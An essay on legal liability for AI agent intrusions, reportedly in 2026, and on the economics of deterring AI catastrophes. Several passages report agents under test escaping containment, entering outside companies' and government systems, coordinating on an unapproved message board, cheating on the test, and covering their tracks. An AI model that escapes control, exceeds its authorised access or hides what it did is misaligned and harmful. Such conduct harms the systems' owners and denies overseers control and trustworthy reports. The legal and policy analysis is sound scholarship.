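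The company's negligence is easiest to prove in version C, because a manager overrode a written warning. The company could not defend itself by showing that the board didn't know. These laws penalise only companies, so the manager would not be fined under any of them. Prosecutors who wanted to punish the manager would have to use the ordinary criminal law.

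## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 and the bills that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task by taking many actions on computers without a human directing each one. The intrusions that became known over the following months killed nobody, but they began with an internal test, as the test case does. Existing criminal law is poorly suited to them, and the laws that legislators, campaigners and scholars have since proposed differ mainly in how much fault they require.

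### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards and relied on a test environment almost entirely cut off from the internet. The models got out on 9 July and two days later entered Hugging Face's production systems, where they carried out about 17,000 actions.

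Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. It also said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Reuters later reported that a customer of Modal, another technology firm, was also a victim.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to a summary by the law firm DWT (2026). Slabe describes the attack as part of the agents' effort to cheat on the test and cover their tracks. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in its review, published on 26 August.

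Whether OpenAI was at fault depends partly on what it knew beforehand. It knew that the models might be good at hacking, because it was testing that ability, and that the safeguards were reduced. None of these accounts mentions a manager who overrode a specific warning, which is the defining fact of version C.

### Anthropic, Meta and government systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. It found that several of its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Meta disclosed something similar in August, according to Slabe.

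Anthropic's explanation resembles version B, in which precautions were inadequate but no individual was to blame. A prosecutor would probably answer that checking the connection is a basic task and must have been somebody's job. OpenAI's case is different because reducing the safeguards was a deliberate decision. The dispute would be over whether the remaining containment was good enough.

By 2 October, Johnson (2026) was describing such incidents as "seemingly routine" in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Nextgov, which published Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Department of Education's website. According to 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news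 report, Senator Josh Hawley also mentioned attacks on the Australian government, private companies and universities.

There are no reports of deaths or injuries from these intrusions, so they provide little evidence of how the law would work after a catastrophe. Instead of suing OpenAI, Hugging Face partnered with it to repair the damage. Slabe thinks this was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Bereaved families would have no such reason to cooperate, and prosecutors might be more willing to bring charges over mass deaths than over stolen data.

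The incidents also cannot show how companies would behave under a harsher law. Anthropic searched for intrusions and found ones that two of its three victims had missed. A company that could be convicted no matter how careful it had been would have less reason to search. No one knows how much less, because no company has tested a frontier model under such a law.

### Investigations and lawsuits

State officials reacted first. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama subpoenaed the company on 24 August under its consumer protection laws. Hawley opened a Senate inquiry with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit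 company a year earlier, then served its own subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco for public nuisance and unfair competition. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first such suit by a US state over the incident. The state wants civil penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to change its business practices. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation. OpenAI replied that the complaint singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

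In its suit, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes these incidents as escapes from containment. The two descriptions may not mean the same thing, since a company can lose control of an agent that never leaves the test environment.

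California's Unfair Competition Law generally requires no proof of intent, and its penalties are civil. Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless accuses OpenAI of fault, saying it "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight. As of early December 2026, no criminal charges have been reported against any of the companies over these intrusions.

### The federal hacking law, element by element

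Prosecutors' main option is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its basic offence is intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The Act also covers access with intent to defraud and sending code with intent to cause damage.

The offender must be a person, which the act defines to include companies but not AI systems, so a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI, acting through its agents, accessed Hugging Face's computers. This may be the easier part to prove, because courts already treat a program as the instrument of whoever launches it. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

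The access must also be unauthorised, and it clearly was, since Hugging Face had not agreed to it. The harm the basic offence requires is obtaining information, which would be easy to prove if the agents took data.

The difficulty is intention. Cohen and colleagues look for a way around it in section 1030(a)(5)(B), which punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards disabled and some outside connection could amount to recklessness.

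That argument covers only the damage, for which recklessness is enough under this provision, but the access must still be intentional. The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limit. The student in *Morris* meant his program to enter other people's computers and was wrong only about how much trouble it would cause. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, a car maker deliberately sent a software update to its customers' vehicles and unintentionally damaged them. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI did not mean its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

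The act protects defendants less once prosecutors have proved intentional access. Another provision punishes intentional unauthorised access that causes damage and loss, even if the offender was not reckless about the damage. Damage therefore works much like an objective condition of punishability in German law, where the offender's fault need not cover the result. The provision still requires that someone be at fault for the access itself.

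Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge". The department's policy supports his view, because it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Bailey also doubted that amending the act would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology.

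An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally. Cohen and colleagues think the order increases the risk for AI companies. It may affect which cases prosecutors pick, but an executive order cannot remove an element from a crime.

### Whether repetition turns surprise into knowledge

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that, with "AI agent" replaced by "OpenAI employee", the published reports on OpenAI "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) agrees that a human who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime.

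Ohm's comparison explains why people find the gap in the law outrageous, but replacing the AI agent with an employee also supplies the missing element of intention. An employee who spends two days breaking into another company's systems intends to do so, and *respondeat superior* would attribute that intention to the employer if it served the employer at least in part. When an AI agent does the same thing, there is no recognised intention to attribute.

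Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, argued to Johnson that the company itself could be at fault. In his view, only the first company to which this happened could say it did not know its agents were capable of it, and no company could say so after a second, third or fourth incident. California's allegation of 80 or more incidents at OpenAI would, if true, strengthen the argument considerably, since most of them could not have come as a complete surprise.

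The argument is convincing on knowledge of the risk but weaker on intention. A haulage firm knows that some of its lorries will be in accidents, yet it does not intend the next one. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the CFAA's basic access offence because it wanted to convict only people who clearly meant to enter someone else's computer. If the company ran similar tests again without improving its containment, the repetition proves recklessness, or at least negligence.

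German prosecutors might have a stronger case on the same facts, because German law treats foreseeing a harm and accepting it as intention. Managers who had seen several escapes and ran the next test anyway could fall under that rule. They would answer that they trusted their new precautions to work, which German courts treat as negligence rather than intention.

Repeated escapes also affect version A. Every developer can learn from each disclosed escape what can go wrong, so relying on precautions that were reasonable in June 2026 may be negligent a year later. Fewer disasters will then happen without anyone being at fault.

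### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The Trump administration has argued for relying on lawsuits rather than new rules, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that existing law might hold nobody responsible for some of what agents do (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to 葉, it would amend the CFAA to create criminal and civil liability for developers and operators, meaning those who use an agent. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable measures to prevent hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

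The test for developers is negligence. The knowledge requirement adds little for a frontier model, since developers routinely test whether such models can hack. A trial would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and the prosecutor would presumably have to prove that they were not. Hawley had described the bill more narrowly, as making companies liable for "reckless design", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A developer who never thought about the danger could be guilty under a negligence test but not under a recklessness test. The test for operators is also odd, because an AI agent has no state of mind in law and so cannot be reckless.

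A negligence offence is compatible with the culpability principle in every country discussed so far, as long as any executive who goes to prison was personally negligent. It also closes the gap in the CFAA in the right way, by holding the company liable for its own poor safeguards instead of for the agent's supposed intention. If courts accept that a developer can be negligent as an organisation, the bill would also cover version B.

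Reports disagree on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham wrote that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they had announced plans to. The news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they "announced" it. No vote had been reported by early December.

### Florida's proposal

Florida's proposal would treat an AI company as an accomplice to a crime. According to Forkast, what appears to be the same proposal would extend liability to those who own, control, distribute or profit from an AI system. After a conviction, a court could impose fines, restitution to victims and an outside monitor, and could suspend the company's operations. Companies would also be criminally and civilly liable for failing to fix known loopholes.

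Aiding and abetting normally requires that the accomplice meant to help and that somebody else committed the crime. It suits a case in which a human uses a chatbot to plan an attack, but when an agent escapes from a test, there is no human criminal to assist. The rule on known loopholes is more useful there, since a company can be at fault for ignoring a weakness even if no one else is.

That rule satisfies the culpability principle because it requires knowledge. Liability for merely profiting from a system would violate the principle, because an investor who had never heard of the loophole would be punished for other people's fault, which the European Court of Human Rights has called inconceivable. The proposal's compatibility with the principle therefore depends largely on whether the knowledge requirement applies to everyone on the list. There is no report that Florida had enacted the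 proposal by December 2026, and its legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027.

### Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence

Slabe proposes a new offence modelled on section 199, the British offence of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the accused company had developed and deployed the system. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

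The main change from section 199 is that no human needs to have committed a crime. The AI system's conduct counts as the act, and whether there was fault depends on the company's precautions. Slabe calls this, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed.

Slabe accepts strict liability for compensation and for some regulatory breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline, but rejects it for serious crimes. He argues that convicting a company that "stood ready to prove it had done everything right" would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express, and could also deter valuable work. He contrasts AI with transporting nuclear waste, which serves one purpose, so society loses little if companies do less of it.

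As with section 199, a court could still convict a careful company that has poor records. The Japanese, Canadian and Strasbourg judgments would probably allow this. German courts would be more reluctant to allow it, because they expect the state to prove guilt.

Slabe's definition of deployment includes internal use of a system. That may not clearly cover testing, and the same uncertainty has already caused trouble with the EU's AI Act. Since OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the intrusions happened, a statute should mention testing expressly. Slabe's proposal appeared in an August 2026 article, and no legislature is reported to have taken it up.

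### Civil bills without fault

The proposals that drop fault altogether belong to civil law. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. The draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Ohm likewise recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths, and Weil has long defended a similar rule for compensation.

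The most detailed text is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for American states. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that American courts have applied to activities such as blasting. Developers would then be liable "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". They could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

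The bill applies only to catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months.

The deaths and injuries can come from one event or accumulate over twelve months. The draft covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure left in square brackets for legislators to settle.

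Up to this point the bill is about compensation, which does not conflict with the culpability principle. But it also lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm involves critical infrastructure. The bill does not define a violation, and its liability section prohibits nothing, so a developer apparently commits a violation simply by causing the catastrophe.

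### Whether the ARCH penalties would be punishment in Europe

If a European country adopted the ARCH Act, its courts would have to classify these penalties under the *Engel* criteria, which go beyond the statute's label. Compensation paid to victims would count as civil. The penalties are added to that compensation and go to the state, so they do not make up for anyone's loss. Their size also suggests that they are punitive, since they would have no cap if a power failure affected several countries.

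A government could reply that the penalties only make developers bear the full cost of the risk they create, one of the bill's stated purposes. This argument would be stronger if the bill tied the size of the penalties to losses that victims cannot recover themselves. It does not, so the European Court of Human Rights would very probably regard the penalties as criminal.

They would then need a defence like the one in *Janosevic*, where the Strasbourg court accepted tax surcharges without proof of fault because the authorities had to cancel them if the mistake was excusable. The ARCH Act has no such defence. A careful developer could rely on *G.I.E.M.*, and the state on the court's statement that the law may punish an objective fact. The EU Court of Justice would be more receptive to the state, especially since the attorney general asks for "appropriate" relief and a judge could presumably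 reduce the amount. In Germany, the 1966 order would be an obstacle to any penalty that amounts to a reproach.

The bill may also apply to individuals. Its definition of a developer includes any person who controls the company through day-to-day authority over building or releasing models, but excludes passive investors and board members who have no such authority. A founder who runs the company might therefore owe an unlimited penalty for a disaster that nobody could have prevented. Constitutional courts protect individuals more strongly than companies, so this is the part of the bill most vulnerable to constitutional challenge in Europe.

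In the United States, these penalties would probably count as civil under *Ward* and *Hudson*, so the main constraint would be the ban on excessive fines. A legislature that wanted a version acceptable in Europe could keep strict liability for compensation and limit the penalties to developers who were at least negligent.

### The Council of Europe's work

The Council of Europe, which drew up the European Convention on Human Rights, has considered AI and criminal liability for several years. In 2020 its committee on crime problems published a study on whether a treaty on the subject was feasible, with automated driving as the main example. That work has apparently not produced a treaty. The Council's general convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to provide remedies for human rights violations but creates no crimes.

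The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, an older treaty that the United States has also joined, is more relevant to the intrusions of 2026. It requires states to punish intentional illegal access to computers. They must also hold a company liable if a person in a leading position commits the offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person lets someone under the company's authority do so. Like the CFAA, the convention is written for human offenders. States may go further in their own law, as a negligence offence like Hawley and Murphy's would.

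### The proposals and the test case

None of these proposals clearly imposes absolute criminal liability. The ones that clearly remove the fault requirement are civil. The criminal ones either require fault or let the company disprove it, though it is unclear whether the Florida proposal does so for those who merely profit.

| Proposal | Type | Fault required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
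| Hawley–Murphy bill | Criminal and civil | Negligence by developers | Announced, no reported vote |
| Florida's proposal | Criminal and civil | Knowledge of a loophole, but unclear for those who merely profit | No reported enactment |
| Slabe's offence | Criminal | Negligence, which the company must disprove | Published article |
| ARCH Act | Civil, with penalties | None | Model bill for states |
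| CLAIM Act | Civil | None | Draft |

In version A, where the company took every reasonable precaution, it would be acquitted under the Hawley–Murphy bill. It would also be acquitted of Slabe's offence if it could prove that it had taken this care. It would owe compensation under either civil bill. Because the disaster disrupted the power supply, the penalty under the ARCH Act would have no upper limit.

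The new offences would add most to existing American law in Version B. No employee committed a crime that a court could attribute to the company, but Slabe's offence would require the company to explain why nobody had checked how the teams' precautions worked together. The Hawley–Murphy bill could lead to the same result if the escaped model caused the power failure by hacking.

In version C, the overridden warning would be strong evidence against the company under every proposal that requires fault. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it, and the risk assessment, because such records can rebut a charge of recklessness. In version C, the same records would help the prosecution's case against the manager. The CFAA's heaviest penalty, life imprisonment for recklessly causing death, would still not apply, because it requires the offender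 to have intentionally damaged a computer. Prosecutors would have to charge the manager with manslaughter or, if Congress had passed the Hawley–Murphy bill before the test, with an offense under that bill.

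## Economic models of deterrence when harm exceeds what a company can pay

Supporters of strict liability for AI companies often argue that, fair or not, it would prevent disasters. Economists have built models to test such arguments. In these models, people weigh the penalty for breaking a rule against what they gain by breaking it, and economists compare the losses under different rules. For AI disasters, the main complication is that a company cannot pay more than it has.

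### Penalties as prices

Economic models of deterrence go back to *Crime and Punishment*, an essay by the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. The expected penalty deters them. It is the size of the penalty multiplied by its probability, so a one in ten chance of a $1,000 fine has an expected cost of $100.

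If conviction were certain and cost the state nothing, the best fine would equal the harm, because people would then offend only when they gained more than others lost. If offenders sometimes escape, the fine has to be higher. With a one in ten chance of conviction, it should be ten times the harm.

Fault plays no part in this calculation. Becker remarks that economists who write about harmful activities almost never mention motive or intent, while lawyers who write about crime always do. The essay suggests defining a crime by the offender's inability to compensate for the harm rather than by the nature of the act. Under that definition, a careful AI company that caused $500 billion of harm and could pay only $100 billion would be a criminal, which is the opposite of what the culpability principle requires.

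Becker prefers fines to prison because a fine only moves money from one party to another, while prison requires guards, buildings and the prisoner's time. The exception is an offender who causes more harm than they can pay for. Economists call such people and companies judgment-proof, and liability beyond what they can pay does not deter them.

### Care, activity and limited assets

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) set out the standard comparison of strict liability and negligence. It assumes that everyone is risk-neutral and that the legal system costs nothing to run. A company decides how carefully to act and how much of the activity to do. If it can pay for all the harm it causes, strict liability leads it to take every precaution that costs less than the harm prevented, and to give up activities that are worth less than their remaining risk. An accurate negligence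 rule ensures that the company takes enough care, but not that it limits its activity, because a careful company pays nothing for the harm it still causes.

Shavell (1986) adds the limit on assets in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, *L* the harm and *y* the company's assets. The best level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*. Under strict liability, a company with assets below *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, so it takes too little care, and if *y* is small enough it takes none.

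Under a negligence rule, the company compares the cost of the care the law requires with the lowest expected cost of taking less care. Shavell proves that it starts to take proper care at a level of assets below the harm, where strict liability would produce less care. This is because proper care removes liability altogether under negligence, but only makes having to pay less likely under strict liability.

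### The test case in numbers

Suppose that each year of testing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $500 billion disaster, and that a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would cut expected harm from $500 million a year to $250 million. It is worth taking because that $250 million reduction exceeds its $200 million cost.

Under strict liability, a disaster costs the company everything it has at stake, up to $500 billion, whether or not it took the precaution. The $200 million precaution lowers the chance of that loss by 1 in 2,000, so it pays for itself only if the company has more than $400 billion at stake.

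Under an accurate negligence rule, a careless company faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its stake, and a careful one faces no liability. The precaution is now worth taking for a company with more than $200 billion at stake, because one thousandth of that stake exceeds $200 million. Companies with between $200 billion and $400 billion at stake would therefore take the precaution under a negligence rule but not under strict liability.

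The stake includes both the cash that victims could collect and the future profits that the owners would lose in a bankruptcy. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would have to be worth four times its turnover for the negligence rule to work and eight times for strict liability to work.

Negligence loses some of its advantage if a disaster would damage the company even without liability. Suppose a disaster would drive away enough customers to halve the company's value, even if a court cleared it. A careful company would then also lose from a disaster, so the negligence threshold rises to about $267 billion. If the disaster alone would destroy the company's whole value, the threshold is $400 billion under either rule, and liability gives the company no additional reason to take care.

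In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan uses similar reasoning to defend negligence as the main basis of AI developers' civil liability. In one example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer way, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under a negligence rule, choosing the safer way might persuade a jury that it had been careful.

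Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows the limits of this argument. A developer with $5 billion faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can cut the chance to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million or to 0.1% for $200 million. The most expensive option is best for society because it prevents $3.8 billion of expected harm. But a developer that does nothing can expect to lose only 2% of its $5 billion, or $100 million, so no rule that only takes its assets after a disaster could make it worth spending $200 million. This conflicts with Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose that option.

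The same ceiling applies in the test case. If a company has less than $200 billion at stake, its expected loss is always less than the cost of the precaution, whether it would pay compensation or a criminal fine. Once victims' claims have used up the company's money, a conviction cannot increase its financial loss.

A natural compromise is to make companies compensate victims regardless of fault but punish them only if they were at fault. When the harm exceeds what a company can pay, compensation alone bankrupts it whether or not it was careful, so a criminal fine for negligence adds no incentive to take care. Punishment adds an incentive only if it falls on managers or comes before the disaster.

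### Mistaken courts and optimistic companies

The negligence threshold of $200 billion assumes that courts can always tell whether a company was careful. In practice, a court may clear a careless company, with probability *a*, or condemn a careful one, with probability *b*. The precaution then saves the company its stake multiplied by *0.001(1 − a) − 0.0005b* each year. If both probabilities are 20%, the threshold rises to about $286 billion. When the two error rates are equal, negligence is better than strict liability at inducing this precaution as long as the rate is below one third.

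Acquitting a careless company weakens incentives more than convicting a careful one, because the careful company is less likely to have a disaster. Suppose that when the prosecutor has to prove negligence, courts acquit 40% of careless companies and convict 5% of careful ones. The threshold is then about $348 billion. If the law instead presumes negligence and allows a due diligence defence, courts might acquit only 5% of careless companies but convict 20% of careful ones, and the threshold would fall to about $235 billion. These error rates are invented, but they illustrate how shifting the burden of proof could improve deterrence while punishing more careful companies.

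The same formula applies to a legal system that cannot convict in version B, where the company's precautions were inadequate but no individual was to blame. If half of all careless disasters are of this kind and the company always escapes liability for them, *a* is 50%. The threshold then rises to $400 billion even if courts make no other mistakes, and the negligence rule no longer has any advantage.

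A company may also underestimate the danger. Suppose it believes that the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 2,000, half the true figure. The negligence threshold doubles to $400 billion. The strict liability threshold doubles to $800 billion, but a company would never owe more than the $500 billion harm. Under strict liability, then, no company that believes this would take the precaution, however rich it was.

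| Assumption | Stake needed under strict liability | Stake needed under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate courts, realistic company | $400 billion | $200 billion |
| Courts wrong 20% of the time in each direction | $400 billion | $286 billion |
| Courts wrong half the time | $400 billion | No stake is enough |
| Company believes the chance is 1 in 2,000 | No stake is enough | $400 billion |
| Courts cannot observe the precaution | $400 billion | No stake is enough |

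All these figures assume that the company cares only about average losses. Friehe (2007) shows that under strict liability, people who dislike risk sometimes take more care when they have too little money to pay for the harm than when they could pay in full. Large companies with many shareholders probably fit the assumption better than individuals do, but a founder whose whole fortune is in one AI company might not.

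### What strict liability does better

The last row of the table shows one strength of strict liability. Some precautions leave no trace that a court could examine, such as how hard engineers think about an odd test result. A negligence rule gives a company no reason to take them, because the court's verdict will be the same whether or not it does. A company that must pay for every disaster it causes has a reason to take them, provided it has enough to lose.

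Strict liability also discourages activities that are too dangerous even when done carefully. A year of testing with the precaution costs society $200 million for the precaution and $250 million in expected harm, or $450 million in total. Under strict liability, a company that could pay the full $500 billion would test only if a year of testing was worth more than $450 million to it. Under negligence, it would test if the year was worth more than $200 million to it.

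When a company's assets can't cover the harm it might cause, neither strict liability nor negligence is always the better rule. In an example where a company has $300 billion at stake and nobody else benefits from its tests, the company would skip the precaution under strict liability and expect to lose $300 million a year if it tested. If testing was worth $250 million a year to the company, it would not test under strict liability. Under negligence, it would test carefully, at a net loss to society of $200 million. If testing was worth $400 million, it would test carelessly under strict liability, at a net loss of $100 million, and carefully under negligence, at a net loss of $50 million.

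Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for compensation, relies partly on this argument. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil holds that courts applying negligence law consider only which extra precautions a company should have taken, so negligence law cannot deal with dangers that no known precaution would remove. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the decision to go ahead as the careless act. In a 1951 English case about a passer-by hit by a cricket ball, one judge said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, it shouldn't be played there at all. Version A of the test case reflects this reply, since it excludes tests that no reasonable company would have run.

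Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about activities that benefit outsiders. If a model helps others find cures or fix software, a company that pays for all the harm but collects only some of the benefit will do too little of this work. Weil would correct this with subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from disabling a particular useful ability that might lead to a claim. A subsidy precise enough to prevent that would be very hard to run.

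### A fine before anything goes wrong

A regulator can avoid the problem of limited assets by fining the company for omitting the precaution. Suppose the fine is $1.5 billion, the AI Act's ceiling for a company with a $50 billion turnover. Omitting the precaution saves $200 million a year, so the fine deters if the company's yearly probability of being fined is above 13.3% ($200 million divided by $1.5 billion). One inspection every seven and a half years would reach that level if inspectors never missed the omission.

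The same fine would be almost useless if the regulator imposed it only after a disaster. Its expected cost would be one thousandth of $1.5 billion, or $1.5 million a year, which is less than a hundredth of the cost of the precaution.

An early fine also deters a company that wrongly believes its model is safe, because the expected penalty depends on the chance of inspection, not the chance of disaster. The fine can also supplement liability. A company with $100 billion at stake under an accurate negligence rule already expects to lose $100 million a year by being careless, so the expected fine only has to supply the other $100 million, and a detection rate of 6.7% is enough.

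But the regulator has to know which precaution to demand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. AI companies usually know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability, but their inability to pay for a catastrophe favours regulation. Fining companies that took the precaution also weakens the incentive to take it, so if inspectors sometimes make this mistake, the detection rate has to exceed the rate of wrongful fines by 13.3 percentage points.

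Such a fine is easy to reconcile with the culpability principle, as long as the company could have known about the requirement and complied. However, it doesn't discourage excessive testing, because a company that complies still pays nothing for the remaining risk.

### Prison when the money runs out

*The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) explains when prison should supplement fines. In its model, a person offends if the gain exceeds *p(f + αx)*, where *p* is the probability of being caught, *f* the fine, *x* the prison term and *α* the amount the offender would pay to avoid each unit of prison time. If the state imprisons people who could still pay more, it could raise the fine and shorten the term, keeping the threat the same while spending less on prisons. The state should therefore take all the money it can before it uses prison. Segerson and Tietenberg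 (1992) add that prison can also be a second-best solution when the law sets fines too low. Both conditions for using prison hold in the test case.

This model assumes that the same person pays the fine and serves the sentence, but in a company, shareholders bear the fine and a manager goes to prison. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, therefore treat the punishment of employees as a separate question. A company has good reason to supervise its managers and dismiss careless ones if it expects to pay for all the harm, but less reason if it cannot pay. Employers also cannot threaten anything as bad as prison.

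In this framework, requiring fault for prison gives managers more reason to be careful, so deterrence and the culpability principle favour the same rule. Suppose a manager would give $50 million to avoid prison, and courts convict accurately after every disaster. If only careless managers go to prison, taking the precaution removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of prison, which is worth $50,000 a year to the manager. If every manager goes to prison after a disaster, the precaution only halves that chance and is worth $25,000 a year. The fault-based rule would therefore deter a manager who could earn a $40,000 bonus by skipping the precaution, but the strict rule would not.

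Even $50,000 is a small sum to a senior executive at a large AI company. The threat is much greater if knowingly omitting a required precaution is itself the offence, whether or not a disaster follows. A 13% yearly chance of conviction would then be equivalent to a loss of about $6.5 million for the same executive.

The threat of prison can also discourage useful work. A manager who might be jailed for a disaster, but who receives only a small share of the benefits of testing, may cancel tests that would have been valuable to everyone else. Under strict liability this fear never goes away, because even a careful manager can be convicted. Some capable people would refuse the job, leaving it to those who worry least about prison.

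Severe punishment can also encourage concealment. Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties harsh enough to destroy a professional firm may discourage it from monitoring its own staff. They discuss the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction. An AI company facing such penalties might avoid keeping records that could prove an offence, and a manager facing prison might make sure nobody put a warning in writing.

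Coffee (2022) notes that threats deter executives, but that prosecutors struggle to identify and convict the most senior ones. Coffee would keep corporate criminal liability because it gives the company a reason to monitor employees, report offences and turn in those responsible. That works only if cooperation leaves the company better off, so Coffee would reserve leniency for companies whose conduct adds to deterrence.

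### Compulsory insurance

Another remedy is to require companies to buy insurance. Weil supports this, and Harvard College's announcement of a talk in February 2026 describes insurance requirements that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Companies with limited assets have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If a company with $100 billion insured itself for $500 billion, four fifths of its premium would pay for harm that it would otherwise leave to the victims. If the law required full insurance, a fair premium would be $500 million a year without the precaution and $250 million with it. The company would spend $200 million on the precaution to save $250 million in premiums. It would also bear the full $450 million cost of testing, made up of the precaution and the premium, so it would stop tests worth less than that.

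This works only if the insurer can check whether the company took the precaution. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the company has no financial reason to take it. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same conclusion and also considers allowing only companies with enough assets to engage in dangerous activities. Such a rule would exclude some companies that could easily pay for the expected harm. In the test case, a company might be able to afford $450 million a year but have far less than $500 billion in assets.

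Insurers may also be unable to cover such a large loss. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, where the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability to the insurance available. The paper notes that an accident could do more damage than victims can be compensated for under this cap.

### Punitive damages for near misses

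Weil's most distinctive proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, addresses harm that nobody can insure. After a near miss, meaning a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, punitive damages would make the company pay for the catastrophic risk while it still can.

Suppose the company has $100 billion, so that $400 billion of the harm would go unpaid, or an expected $400 million a year. If a near miss causing $1 billion of damage has a 2% chance of happening each year, courts could recover this amount by adding $20 billion in punitive damages to each near miss. A precaution that halved the chance of both kinds of accident would then save the company an expected $210 million a year on near misses and $50 million on the disaster itself. The company would pay the $200 million for the precaution, although its assets are far below both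 of the original thresholds.

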